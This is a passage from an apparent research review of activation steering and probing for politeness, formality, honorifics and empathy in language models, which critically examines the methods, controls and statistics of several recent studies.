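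For each of the two vectors, the positive and negative seed texts differ in substance as well as in manner. For counter-offers, the buyer in the positive text asks "Would you be open to meeting somewhere around $70?", while the buyer in the negative one insists on $60. The vector could capture a willingness to pay more along with the softer phrasing. The positive text is also an indirect request, the feature that later rose from 11% to 37%. For strategic politeness, the buyer in the positive text accepts the seller's reasons for the price, while the buyer in the negative one rejects them and calls the price "way too high". A buyer can reject a price politely, but a vector built from these texts can't separate politeness from giving in.

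Similar doubts apply to the choice of layer. Chebrolu and colleagues chose it using short prompts that end just before a decisive word. In one printed example, Person A asks whether a $150 item could go for $120, and Person B begins "That's definitely". The desired next word is "possible", and the undesired word in its companion example is "impossible". This tests whether Person B accepts an offer. "That's definitely impossible" may be blunt, but competent bargainers are often blunt. Person B is also the seller, whereas the steered model played the buyer. The other two printed examples under "negotiation" concern newspaper pieces about crime and inequality. The instructions for generating these prompts define the correct word for negotiation as one that makes a counter-offer, and they don't mention politeness.

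Two of the numbers also need explaining. Chebrolu and colleagues describe the test as covering 5,155 dialogues. With that many in each condition, the difference between 38% and 44% gratitude would be about six standard errors, and p would be far smaller than the reported 0.163, which fits roughly 250 to 300 dialogues per condition. The agreement rate rose from 0.41 to 0.78 while they were choosing α on 100 separate dialogues, but the results list it as 4.20 for the steered buyer. Since each negotiation either succeeds or fails, 4.20 is presumably a percentage, which would mean that agreement fell from 78% to about 4% between tuning and testing.

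Using a language model as the seller limits what the economic results can show. Chebrolu and colleagues told it to respond to the buyer's tone and to make a sensible counter-offer to a polite buyer who gave good reasons, but language models don't necessarily react to politeness. Li and colleagues had models play Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to vote each other out, and rewrote one player's messages to be blunt or warm. Over 2,890 replays, no version shifted the other players' trust by more than 0.01 points on a ten-point scale beyond the control, and none had a clear effect on votes. If Mistral is similarly unresponsive as the seller, even perfect strategic politeness wouldn't get the buyer a better price. People might respond differently. Chebrolu and colleagues had annotators rate 200 negotiation items, but they report only how well the annotators agreed, not the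 scores for each condition.

### Why markers miss strategy

All six politeness measures come from ConvoKit, a toolkit for analysing conversations, which labels the features "politeness strategies". Soubki and colleagues grant that such features help predict how polite a message seems, but describe them as groups of words, found by word matching, and a simple approximation of what Brown and Levinson meant by a strategy.

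Dutt and colleagues argue that most earlier work reduced politeness to a rating or to a choice between polite and impolite. Models trained this way, they say, mainly learn overt markers and miss indirect strategies that don't use them. For example, "Thank you so much! Sorry to ask, but would you possibly take $20?" contains several markers but may still insult someone selling a $150 bicycle. "I've got $120 on me" contains none, but it lets the seller offer a discount without having to refuse a request.

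Their alternative is to label what each utterance does to each person's face. An utterance can raise or attack the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which gives eight acts. They labelled 296 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.85). Among people who donated, 36% of utterances supported the other person's positive face, compared with 21% among those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and agreeing to donate itself counts as support, but it connects the labels to the outcome of a negotiation. A steering experiment could use the same labels to check whether the buyer had changed its approach or only its vocabulary.

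Automatic labelling would be risky, however. The classifier Dutt and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of about 0.6 averaged over the acts (1 would be perfect), and the one Soubki and colleagues trained on Wikipedia discussions reached 0.51. Off-record politeness is especially hard to detect. When Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the comments Zhao and Hawkins had collected, it found only 1 of the 14 off-record ones. The human annotators had known what the speaker privately thought, which matters because "It was interesting" is a polite evasion from someone who would give the performance zero hearts but may be sincere from someone else. In a bargaining experiment, the raters would therefore need to know the most the buyer was willing to pay.

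Rewording a message can't easily produce this strategy either. When Li and colleagues had a model turn 13 game messages into hints, their two human checkers agreed that only one had kept its meaning. An accusation that named a suspect became a remark about letting everyone draw their own conclusions. To hint successfully, a speaker has to know what the listener can work out, and counting hedges or thanks doesn't measure that.

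### Letting the input set the strength

Chebrolu and colleagues accept that a fixed vector supplies a direction without any sense of when it is appropriate. One remedy they suggest is to let the steering strength respond to the conversation, so that

h′ = h + α(x)v

where x is the conversation so far. This is the natural reply to the objection from context if context determines only how much politeness a message needs. As Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, observe, several existing methods already fit this pattern. Ablation is one of them, since the amount of v it removes differs for every activation.

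Another simple policy is to bring every activation to the same target t along v:

α = t − (h · v)/(v · v)

In the earlier two-number example, v was (3, −1), and the positive examples averaged 1.3 on this measure. With 1.3 as the target, the policy pushes an activation of (2, 4), which measures 0.2, up by 1.1 and pulls an activation of (6, 3), which measures 1.5, back by 0.2. This prevents overshooting, but it would also give the dealer and the grieving daughter the same amount of politeness, removing the variation that makes politeness strategic. The target has to depend on the situation, so something other than v has to assess it.

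Much of the work on adaptive steering strength has a different purpose. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets a separate strength for each layer and token position to balance control against coherence. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) chooses the strength for each input so that the steered activation lands in a stable region, and tests this by switching the language of the output. Both approaches might keep a polite buyer's messages coherent, but neither is designed to detect whether the seller is grieving.

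The closest evidence for social style comes from *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), which tests gated methods that use the input to control the steering and combine several behaviours at once. When the output had to be both formal and unbiased, a fixed vector scored 31.8 out of 100 on average, while the two gated methods scored 83.7 and 96.4. When it had to be formal and non-toxic, the fixed vector scored 74.7 and the better gated method 99.7. Fixed steering can therefore fail because of how the vector is applied, even if the model has a usable direction.

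Dependence on the input isn't enough, since two rival methods that also use the input averaged only 21.5 and 54.3 on text meant to be both formal and unbiased. Prompting scored 95.8, almost the same as the better gated method. This task only requires combining styles, which is simpler than deciding how formal to be with a particular person.

Zhu and Zhu add a steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or over a short span starting there, and the model then generates the rest without steering. Politeness is one of the behaviours they steer, using a difference-of-means vector computed from PoliteGuard, a data set of texts labelled for politeness. Across four models and five tasks, these brief interventions often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to the models' general abilities. They were also competitive with two adaptive policies. The overall result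 isn't specific to politeness, but it suggests a way to use a fixed vector while keeping responses sensitive to context, since the vector is added only briefly and the model generates all later words from the whole conversation.

If a gated method did produce well-judged politeness, it would be unclear where the judgement came from. The model's own activations might represent the right amount of politeness, and the gate might only extract it. Or the gate might have learned the rule from its training examples, in which case v would affect only tone. A useful control would be to shuffle the strengths, so that each conversation gets the value calculated for another. If a steered buyer does equally well with shuffled strengths, matching them to the conversation contributes nothing. Li and colleagues used a similar check in Werewolf, where a player was warm to trusted listeners and blunt to the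 rest in one condition, and the reverse in another.

### Formality and honorifics across languages

Formality is easier to study than politeness, and vectors for it seem to carry over between languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steers formality in nine languages using features from a sparse autoencoder, including languages such as Amharic and Georgian that were not used to find the features. About 90% of the steered texts stayed in the intended language, with rates above 95% for Japanese, Hebrew and Russian and above 80% for the others. Most of the remaining texts switched to English, mainly when steered towards informality. This suggests that the informal direction is partly a direction for informal English.

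These results concern tone rather than strategy, because a formal message can be rude and may seem cold to a friend. Japanese is a stricter test because its honorifics build the social situation into the grammar. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) takes these honorifics as a target for interpretability research and distinguishes respectful, humble and polite forms. The right form depends on the relationship between speaker and listener and on whom the verb refers to. A shop assistant uses the respectful verb *goran ni naru* for a customer looking at something, but the humble verb *haiken suru* for the assistant looking at something that belongs to the customer.

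A vector that simply promoted respectful forms would get the first sentence right but the second badly wrong, because the assistant would be honouring himself. One that increased the model's general concern for the customer could get both right, if the model still tracked who was looking. Experimenters could score the result by checking the grammar rather than judging tact. No published experiment appears to have done this with an honorific vector. A direct test of strategic politeness would require steering politeness while varying the listener, the stakes and the speaker's goal, and no published experiment seems to have done that either.

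## Empathy as setting a task aside to help someone

In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), Cadile defines empathy as the willingness to give up efficiency at a task to meet a person's need. This differs from a warm tone, which a language model can adopt without doing its assigned task any worse. Cadile then investigates whether one direction in a model's activations captures that willingness.

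Psychologists usually treat helping as a result of empathy, not as empathy itself. Genzer, Ben Adiva and Perry (2023), in *Empathy*, describe empathy as a cognitive and emotional bridge between people that promotes helpful behaviour. The EPITOME scheme is even further from Cadile's definition. "I've stopped the game and called an ambulance" would score 0 on all three of its parts, while "This must be terrifying. Anyway, your move" would score 2 on Interpretations. A direction for empathy as Cadile defines it may therefore have little in common with a direction for empathy as EPITOME scores it.

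### The scenarios and the texts

The scenarios come from Empathy-in-Action, a benchmark of five games. In each game, the model has an objective that competes with a person's need. One of the games involves suicide.

Cadile built the direction from pairs of contrasting texts, not from choices that models made while playing. Other language models wrote 50 pairs based on the scenarios. Their instructions for the empathic texts describe an assistant that "deeply values human wellbeing and emotional connection" and puts compassion first even when the task suffers. The instructions for the other texts describe a task-focused assistant that treats everything in the scenario "as variables to be optimized". Cadile used 35 pairs to find the direction and kept 15 to test it.

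These texts were run through three models: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama that lacks the usual safety training. If Dolphin also had an empathy direction, safety training could not be the cause.

The 15 held-out pairs are essential because an activation contains thousands of numbers, and in a space that large some direction will separate almost any 35 texts from any other 35, whatever they are about.

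### Near-perfect detection

The probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.00 at each model's best layer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen empathic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-empathic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 15 texts of each kind there are 225 comparisons, and an AUROC of 0.996 means that the non-empathic text scored higher in one of them. Dolphin's AUROC was 0.996, close to those of the safety-trained models.

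This is strong evidence that all three models represent some difference between the two sets of texts, but much weaker evidence that the difference is empathy. Writers were told to be compassionate for one set and to optimise for the other, and these instructions affect vocabulary, sentence length, formality and how often the text mentions feelings. A probe could separate the texts using any of these.

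Cadile also tested detection with keywords removed, which guards against a probe that only responds to words such as "compassion". But a text written by an assistant that sees a person as a variable will sound different even without those words. A better test would use texts by writers who all received the same neutral instructions, some of whom chose to set the task aside to help and some of whom didn't.

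It would also help to hold out every pair from one game. If the 50 pairs are spread evenly over the five games, each game has ten, so a test set of 15 must share at least one game with the training set. The probe may have learned only what helping looks like in those games.

Cadile has since acknowledged part of this problem in an online discussion, writing that the synthetic pairs are clean for extracting a probe but artificial. The planned second version would use real outputs from the games and multi-turn conversations in which the trade-off is less obvious.

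### Beyond the instructed texts

Cadile also went beyond the contrasting pairs by comparing the Phi-3 probe's scores on 12 completions with the benchmark's scores for empathic behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.71 (p < 0.01). This suggests that the probe detects something related to behaviour. But with only 12 completions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91, so the relationship could be weak or very strong.

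The probes from different models hardly agreed. Phi-3's probe had a correlation of −0.06 with Qwen's and 0.18 with Dolphin's. Cadile's explanation is that all three models encode empathy linearly but in different coordinates. On this view, a direction taken from one model has no meaning in another until someone finds a mapping between their coordinates.

The models' activations have different coordinates and even different lengths: 3,072 numbers in Phi-3-mini, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. So a correlation between the probes presumably compares the scores they give to the same texts, with each probe applied to its own model's activations. Different coordinates wouldn't make those scores disagree, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperatures correlate perfectly despite their different scales.

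The disagreement is also hard to reconcile with the detection results. Probes that classify the test texts almost perfectly must largely agree on which ones are empathic. The near-zero correlations therefore probably come from other texts, such as the 12 completions. If so, the probes agree on texts whose writers were instructed to be empathic or efficient, but disagree on texts where a model was simply responding. This would be expected if the probes had learned to recognise the instructions.

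A less damaging possibility is that there was too little data. With only 12 texts, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.44 to 0.68. Scoring a few hundred ordinary completions with all three probes would settle the question with little effort.

### Empathy or a lack of interest in the task

All the texts, including the empathic ones, had negative projections onto the direction. Cadile takes this to mean that the direction captures the absence of task focus rather than the presence of empathy.

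The sign can't show this, because zero has no special meaning on such a scale. Suppose the empathic texts have an average activation of (2, 1) and the task-focused texts (6, 2). The difference of means is (−4, −1), and the averages' dot products with it are −9 and −26. Both are negative, though the empathic one is higher. If we instead measure activations from the midpoint between the two averages, (4, 1.5), the dot products become 8.5 and −8.5, even though the texts and the direction haven't changed. AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on which text scores higher.

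Cadile's interpretation could still be right, for a different reason. In every pair, one text has more concern for the person and less concern for the task, so subtracting the averages combines the two. To separate them, an experimenter would need texts that show both kinds of concern or neither. For example, a courier who meets an injured cyclist could help and still deliver the parcel on time, or could ignore the cyclist and abandon the parcel out of boredom. The direction measures disengagement from the task if the bored courier scores as high as one who gives up the delivery to help, and concern for the cyclist if the courier who does both scores high.

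More generally, a steering vector may not encode the concept it is named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla used sparse autoencoders to split steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model into features. If a vector encodes its concept, that concept's own feature should be among the main components. It was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance for any of the four steering methods at any of the five layers. The autoencoders may be partly responsible, because they can spread one concept over several features or miss it. Even so, a vector made from texts labelled "empathic" could work mainly through features other than empathy.

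### What the steering results show

Cadile then tried both adding the direction to each model's activations during generation and subtracting it. The reported success rates are 65.3% for Qwen, 61.7% for Phi-3 and 94.4% for Dolphin. The rate was 50% in the scenario involving suicide, and Cadile concludes that safety-critical content resists manipulation.

Whether a 50% success rate is a failure depends on how success is defined. If success means any shift in the intended direction, a vector that changed replies at random would also succeed about half the time. Steering would then have done no better than chance in the suicide scenario, and Qwen's overall rate would be only 15 points above chance. If success means that the model helps, there is no fixed chance level, and the rate should be compared with how often the unsteered model helps. If the unsteered model already responds well to a suicidal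 person, steering has little room to improve its replies, which could look like resistance to steering.

The overall rates don't match the results printed for individual conditions either:

| Model | Rate stated in the text | Average of the six printed rows |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 97.2% |

Each stated rate is about three points lower. The gap could come from weighting the rows by different numbers of completions or from including results that the table leaves out. The two sets of figures may also come from different rounds of the experiment. Cadile at first suspected that competing objectives interfere with steering, but later found that the apparent interference was partly due to an experimental error, because the prompts had left out the context that creates pressure to be empathic. The conclusion repeats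 the lower figures for Qwen and Dolphin without explaining the gap. The gap is too small to change the ranking of the models, but it makes differences of a few points hard to rely on.

The comparison between layers has a similar weakness. Steering Qwen at layer 16 succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 58.3% at layer 12, although the probes detected empathy equally well at both. Cadile infers that the best layer for detecting a behaviour may not be the best layer for steering it. This is plausible, since a probe can decode a direction that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But the percentages match 9 and 7 successes out of 12, and if those are the counts, the inference depends on a difference of two completions.

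### Dolphin's collapse

Adding the direction to Dolphin's activations nearly always worked, but subtracting it produced empty outputs and fragments of code. Phi-3 and Qwen stayed coherent with both addition and subtraction, Qwen even at steering strengths of 20 and −20. These values can't be compared directly with the 2.5 in the bargaining experiment.

Cadile suggests that safety training makes a model more robust to steering without preventing manipulation, but accepts that one uncensored model is not enough to establish this. Qwen and Dolphin also differ in more than safety training. They are built on different companies' base models, with different training data and activations of different sizes, so the same steering strength may have a small effect on one and a large effect on the other. Comparing Dolphin with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B would come much closer to isolating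 the effect of safety training.

The collapse also doesn't show that Dolphin needs the empathy direction to write. Cadile describes the result as a difference between adding and removing empathy, but steering subtracts a fixed vector, while ablation removes only the component already present. In the earlier two-number example, ablating v = (3, −1) moved the neutral reply (1, 2) only slightly, to (0.7, 2.1). Subtracting v once would move it to (−2, 3), whose dot product with v is −9, far outside the range of the neutral examples. "Anti-empathy" steering therefore pushes the model towards an extreme, and an empty output is a sign of damage rather than a cold reply.

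Cadile also takes the asymmetry to suggest that the probe has found genuine empathy features. To test this, one would want to add and subtract random vectors of the same length. If they also wreck Dolphin's output, the collapse isn't specific to empathy. The coherence check was fairly crude, since it relied on counting keywords and detecting repetition.

### Measuring the sacrifice itself

Since this definition of empathy is about what a model gives up, a natural way to measure it is by the losses the model accepts. *ai compassion tictactoe* (2025), a small experiment, had several versions of Anthropic's Claude each play 1,000 games in which the opponent's message either did or didn't suggest distress. Against the distressed player, Claude 3.6 Sonnet won 10% fewer games and Claude Opus lost almost 10% more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed unaffected. An emotional message might simply distract a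 model and make it play worse, so a cheerful message of the same length would be a useful control.

A similar game could test Cadile's direction in an open model. If adding the vector makes the model lose more often only to distressed opponents, it has become more responsive to people's needs. If it loses more often to everyone, the vector has probably just reduced its effort to win. *HarvestBench*, a simulation by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), would allow finer measurements. Its agents direct two tractors to harvest corn and must give something up to avoid the animals in the field. An experimenter could raise the steering strength step by step and record how much the agent gives up. However, concern for animals may not use the same direction as concern for people.

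Better examples for building the vector are also available. *EmpathyAgent* (2025) presents two action sequences for the same scenario and uses human feedback to decide which is more empathetic. A vector built from these pairs would depend on people's judgements about actions rather than on whether a writer had been told to play a caring assistant.

But sometimes the empathetic choice is to finish the task. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests advice in four kinds of situation, defined by whether the user is distressed and whether some constraint stands in the way of their goal. When both are true, the typical failure is to comfort the user and leave the practical problem unsolved. When the user is distressed but faces no constraint, they need comfort, and the typical failure is to offer solutions they didn't ask for. A vector that makes a model drop its task would probably help in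 the second case and do harm in the first, where the model helps by finishing the task.

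## Separate directions for understanding and for emotional response

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) tested two directions in the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, one for understanding a person and one for responding to their feelings. A single empathy direction can't show whether a model separates the two. This study has the most thorough controls of the experiments on steering empathy.

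Jisun built both directions from EPITOME labels, using Emotional Reactions for "Resonance" and Interpretations for "Recognition", and left out Explorations. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) divides empathy differently. It defines cognitive empathy as identifying what another person feels and affective empathy as producing a fitting response, so "This must be terrifying" could be evidence of both.

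### Finding the directions

For each part of empathy, Jisun took 100 replies that EPITOME's annotators had scored 2 and 100 that they had scored 0, all from the Reddit data. Jisun gave each one to the model as an exchange between a client and a counsellor, recorded the activation at the last token, before the model generated any text, and computed the difference between the two groups' means at every layer.

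The two sets of replies also differ in wording, and the direction might reflect only that. To check, Jisun ran the texts through a separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to reduce each list to one "surface score". Jisun then used this score to predict each text's position along the direction, and subtracted the prediction from the actual position to get a remainder. On held-out examples, the original positions separated the two sets by 1.33 to 2.32 standard deviations, and the remainders by 0.67 to 1.10. The surface score therefore accounts for a good part of the separation, but not all of it.

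This control applies only to detection. Jisun used the remainders to choose a layer, but the steering vector was the original difference of means, which still includes any differences in wording. Annotators scored only the reply, but the activation reflects both the client's post and the reply, so the vector may also include differences between the posts. If posts about panic attacks attract warmer replies than posts about homework, the vector will partly represent panic attacks.

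### Steering in standard deviations

Jisun scaled each direction to a length of 1, giving a vector u, and measured the standard deviation σ of the activations' positions along it. Steering then followed the formula

h′ = h + ασu

with α between −8 and 8. If σ is 0.5, then α = 8 adds a vector of length 4. Since the two sets of examples lie only one or two standard deviations apart, α = 8 is several times the gap between them. Weak steering is therefore an unlikely explanation for a small effect.

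The models answered 50 prompts, 40 from emotional-support conversations and 10 neutral ones, while Jisun added the vector at one layer and at every token. Each model always output the most likely next token, so only the steering could make its replies to a given prompt differ.

Measuring α in standard deviations complicates the comparison with random directions. Activations vary less along a random direction, so the same α adds a shorter vector. At α = 8, replies steered with the Interpretations vector had an average similarity of 0.79 to Qwen's unsteered replies, compared with 0.94 for a random vector (1 would mean no change). When Jisun made the random vectors as long as the Interpretations vector, the two similarities were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.79. A large change in the replies is therefore evidence that the vector was long, regardless of what it represents.

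A reply can also change a great deal without becoming more or less empathic. Jisun quotes two replies to a person whose sibling has stopped talking to them. One begins "I'm so sorry to hear that" and the other "I can sense the pain in your voice". They have few words in common, but both offer sympathy and reassurance, and GPT-4o gave them almost the same ratings.

### Positive controls

Jisun scored the replies with three automated instruments. Two were LLM judges, GPT-4o and Moonshot AI's moonshot-v1-128k, which rated cognitive and affective empathy separately from 1 to 7. The third was an EPITOME classifier that Jisun retrained on the Reddit data. It gives a probability for each level, and the score is the expected level:

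score = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂

With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the score is 1.1.

A flat score under steering is informative only if the instrument could have detected a real change. Jisun therefore first ran a positive control to check whether each instrument could separate unsteered replies to emotional prompts from those to neutral prompts. For affective empathy, all three instruments separated them in every model, by at least 2.6 standard deviations. The two judges also agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance; this alpha is unrelated to steering strength).

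The classifier takes both the prompt and the reply as input, so it might have been detecting emotional prompts. Jisun replaced every prompt with the same placeholder and the separation hardly changed, so the replies themselves must differ.

### A partial shift in Emotional Reactions

Adding the Emotional Reactions vector raised the classifier's score for Emotional Reactions in all three models. Jisun compares each gain with the natural gap, the difference between the model's average scores on emotional and neutral prompts.

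| Model | Gain from α = 0 to α = 8 | Natural gap | Gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

All three gains are statistically significant, but only Qwen's is strong evidence of a usable direction. Llama's gain appeared at layer 10, where the original positions separated the examples best, but not at layer 5, which was chosen using the surface control. Raising α to as high as 24 did not increase Gemma's gain.

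The percentages somewhat understate the effect, because replies to emotional prompts start at the upper end of the gap and scores can't exceed 2. Qwen's gap of 1.10 means that its replies to emotional prompts already averaged at least 1.10, so steering could add at most 0.90. In Llama, steering could add at most 0.61 to such replies, or 44% of the gap. Neutral prompts contributed almost nothing to the gains, so Qwen's gain on emotional prompts alone was about 0.36, a respectable share of at least 40% of the possible increase.

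The effect also seems specific to Emotional Reactions in Qwen and Llama. On the same prompts, the Emotional Reactions vector raised the Emotional Reactions score by 0.31 more than the Interpretations vector did in Qwen, and by 0.14 more in Llama. In Gemma the difference was −0.01. (The changes printed separately for each vector imply differences of 0.38 in Qwen and 0.18 in Llama. The two sets of figures may come from different completions, but they support the same conclusion.) The Emotional Reactions vector also lowered the Interpretations score in Qwen and Llama, so it wasn't simply raising every empathy score. Twelve random vectors of the same length changed Qwen's Emotional Reactions score by only 0.016 on average.

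The meaning of the classifier's score is less certain. The classifier learned from the same set of labels that supplied the vector's examples, so a vector that only adds emotional language could raise the score. GPT-4o's ratings also rose in Qwen, by 0.66 points between α = −8 and α = 8, but this was less than the one point Jisun had set as the smallest change of practical importance. The Moonshot judge did not confirm the rise.

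### Why the Interpretations result is unmeasurable

Adding the Interpretations vector produced no reliable gain in any model. Jisun calls this result "unmeasurable" rather than evidence of no effect, because the instruments that measure cognitive empathy did poorly when they were tested themselves.

The two judges agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 in Gemma, 0.24 in Llama and −0.02 in Qwen. GPT-4o rated replies to emotional prompts as much more understanding than replies to neutral ones in all three models, but the Moonshot judge did so only in Gemma. One possible reason is that a good answer to a factual question also shows a kind of understanding.

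The classifier separated the two kinds of reply moderately in Llama and Gemma (by 0.62 and 0.67 standard deviations) and not at all in Qwen. Jisun also tested it on 617 labelled replies held out from training, and it never predicted the middle level. Only 23 of those replies had that label, so the classifier could ignore the level and still be right 82% of the time. Ha and colleagues likewise report that their classifiers for Interpretations and Explorations behave as if the only levels were 0 and 2. Such a classifier can detect when a reply gains a clear interpretation, but it is poorly suited to detecting when an existing interpretation becomes more perceptive.

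Steering would probably produce subtler differences, so Jisun tested the classifier on 16 pairs of replies written by hand. The replies in each pair had the same warm opening and closing, but in the middle one named the person's particular experience and the other said something generic. An invented example is "It sounds as if you've lost the one person who remembers your childhood" versus "Family arguments are hard". The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, by 0.12 on average, which was not significant (p = 0.16).

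With only 16 pairs, this test would miss many real differences. The average difference was 0.38 of its standard deviation, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would require about 55 pairs. Jisun allows for this by writing that the classifier "lacks demonstrated sensitivity" to fine differences, which is enough reason not to treat a flat score as evidence that the vector does nothing.

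The Interpretations score did fall when the Interpretations vector was added, by 0.13 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.15 in Gemma (at α = 4, because Gemma's text collapsed at α = 8). None of these drops was significant after correction for Jisun's 54 comparisons, but the vector was meant to raise the score, and Gemma's drop is most of its natural gap of 0.21. A larger experiment might find that the vector lowers it.

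### Weaknesses in the classifiers, labels and judges

The EPITOME classifier has a more basic defect that also affects the Emotional Reactions result. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, inserted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" into replies from 1,000 ordinary conversations, where they made no sense. The original classifier marked 997 of these replies as showing Emotional Reactions. When the phrase was "I feel the same way", it marked 990 as showing Interpretations. The results were nearly identical for technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

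Some of Qwen's gain in Emotional Reactions could therefore come from extra apologies. This defect also suggests that the scores in Jisun's placeholder test may have held up without the prompts because the classifier makes little use of prompts, which would make the result less reassuring. For Interpretations, Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that their classifier mistook phrases such as "You are not alone" for strong interpretations. The second reply about the sibling contains almost exactly these words.

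The labels behind the classifier are also doubtful. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts score 200 conversations, some of them from EPITOME's Reddit data. Median agreement (weighted kappa) between pairs of experts was 0.76 for Explorations, where questions are easy to spot, but only 0.29 for Interpretations. The crowdworkers who produced EPITOME's labels found strong interpretations in 50% of these conversations and the experts in 20%, so the experts agreed with at most two in five of the crowdworkers' strong ratings.

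This problem also affects the steering vector, because Jisun used the same crowdworker labels to choose the 100 examples of high understanding. If the experts' standard is right, many of those replies may show little understanding, and a better classifier would not fix a vector built from them.

LLM judges can do better than this, at least on some texts. In Kumar and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts on Interpretations was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for the crowdworkers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 between LLM judges and experts on three qualities of supportive replies. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) finds the reverse of Jisun's pattern, with LLM ratings agreeing with trained annotators most on Interpretations (0.749) and least on Emotional Reactions (0.601).

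The difference is likely because measures of agreement fall when the texts are all alike. Therapists and forum users vary widely in how much understanding they show, whereas one chat model's replies may all sound about equally understanding. When Ha and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score unsteered replies from Llama, the average for Interpretations was 1.875 out of 2, which left almost no room for improvement. Their classifier gave the same replies an average of 0.46, so whether an experiment finds an effect could depend on which of the two it uses.

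When an LLM judge scores replies near the top of its scale, people may still notice differences that it misses. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, describes replies that an LLM judge gave full marks because they were polite, constructive and free of misinformation. Human raters, who were looking for emotional validation among other things, disagreed with those scores.

### Removing the Interpretations direction from Gemma

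Jisun also removed each direction from every layer and every token while the models wrote, and compared the results with those from removing five random directions. Removing the directions had no clear effect in Llama or Qwen, although with 15 prompts Jisun could not have detected a change smaller than about one point on the judges' seven-point scale.

Removing the Interpretations direction from Gemma lowered the classifier's Interpretations score on 50 prompts to 0.11, compared with 0.31 when Jisun removed random directions. This drop is as large as Gemma's natural gap, so the classifier's trouble with fine distinctions doesn't rule out a real effect. The Emotional Reactions score stayed close to its maximum.

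GPT-4o's rating of cognitive empathy also fell, by 0.40 points, but the replies had shrunk from about 100 words to 66. GPT-4o rated longer replies higher, by about 0.0067 points per word, so the 34 missing words account for roughly 0.23 of the drop. After Jisun adjusted for both length and differences between prompts, the remaining drop was 0.13, which is not significant. The same adjustment barely changed the drop in the classifier's score, from 0.20 to 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.35). The classifier processes only the first 64 tokens of a reply, so removing the end of a long reply has little effect on its score.

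This is the study's best evidence that a model needs a direction linked to understanding, but it is modest. Because the scale effectively has two levels, a fall from 0.31 to 0.11 would correspond to a drop from about 8 of 50 replies containing a strong interpretation to only 3.

Gemma's lower score after the Interpretations direction was removed may not reflect a loss of understanding in particular. As with the sentiment ablation, random directions are a weak comparison. Gemma's two empathy directions also point in substantially opposite ways, so removing one removes part of the other. Adding the Interpretations direction also seemed to lower the score. If both results are real, the simplest explanation is that either intervention disrupts Gemma's usual phrasing. Removing a direction for something unrelated that varies just as much, such as formality, would help test this.

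### The human panel

Six volunteers compared pairs of replies without knowing which were steered. As with the automated instruments, Jisun first checked whether they could recognise differences that were meant to be there. Their results were close to chance. On eight handwritten pairs that differed in warmth, they chose the warmer reply in 23 of 42 decisions, excluding six answers of "same", and on eight pairs that differed in understanding, they were right in 21 of 47.

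The panel's opinions of Qwen's steered replies are therefore uninformative. The panel preferred the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and answered "same" 19 times. Jisun concludes that the panel could not measure whether people notice the change.

The readers may be at fault, since Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers often disagree with experts about empathy. The pairs may also be at fault, since *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that users tend to agree on which of two answers to the same question is more empathetic. Some of its test pairs are similar in length and content and differ only subtly in empathy. Three to five people rated each answer in advance, and the answer with the higher median rating counted as more empathetic.

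Jisun's pairs had no such check, and the correct answers depended on one person's view of warmth and understanding. If six readers can't see the intended difference, it may be too slight or too personal to serve as a test. The same doubt applies to the 16 pairs on which the classifier failed, which were also handwritten. The classifier got 69% of those right, while the volunteers were right in 45% of their decisions about understanding on the panel's pairs. It would be worth having trained raters score all the pairs before using them to judge a classifier.

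### Interventions that remain untested

Jisun ruled out one explanation for the weak steering, that a model may use one direction when reading about empathy and another when writing with it. A second Interpretations direction, built from activations recorded while the models wrote their own replies, had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 to 0.20 with the first, but steering with it still changed GPT-4o's ratings by at most 0.20 points.

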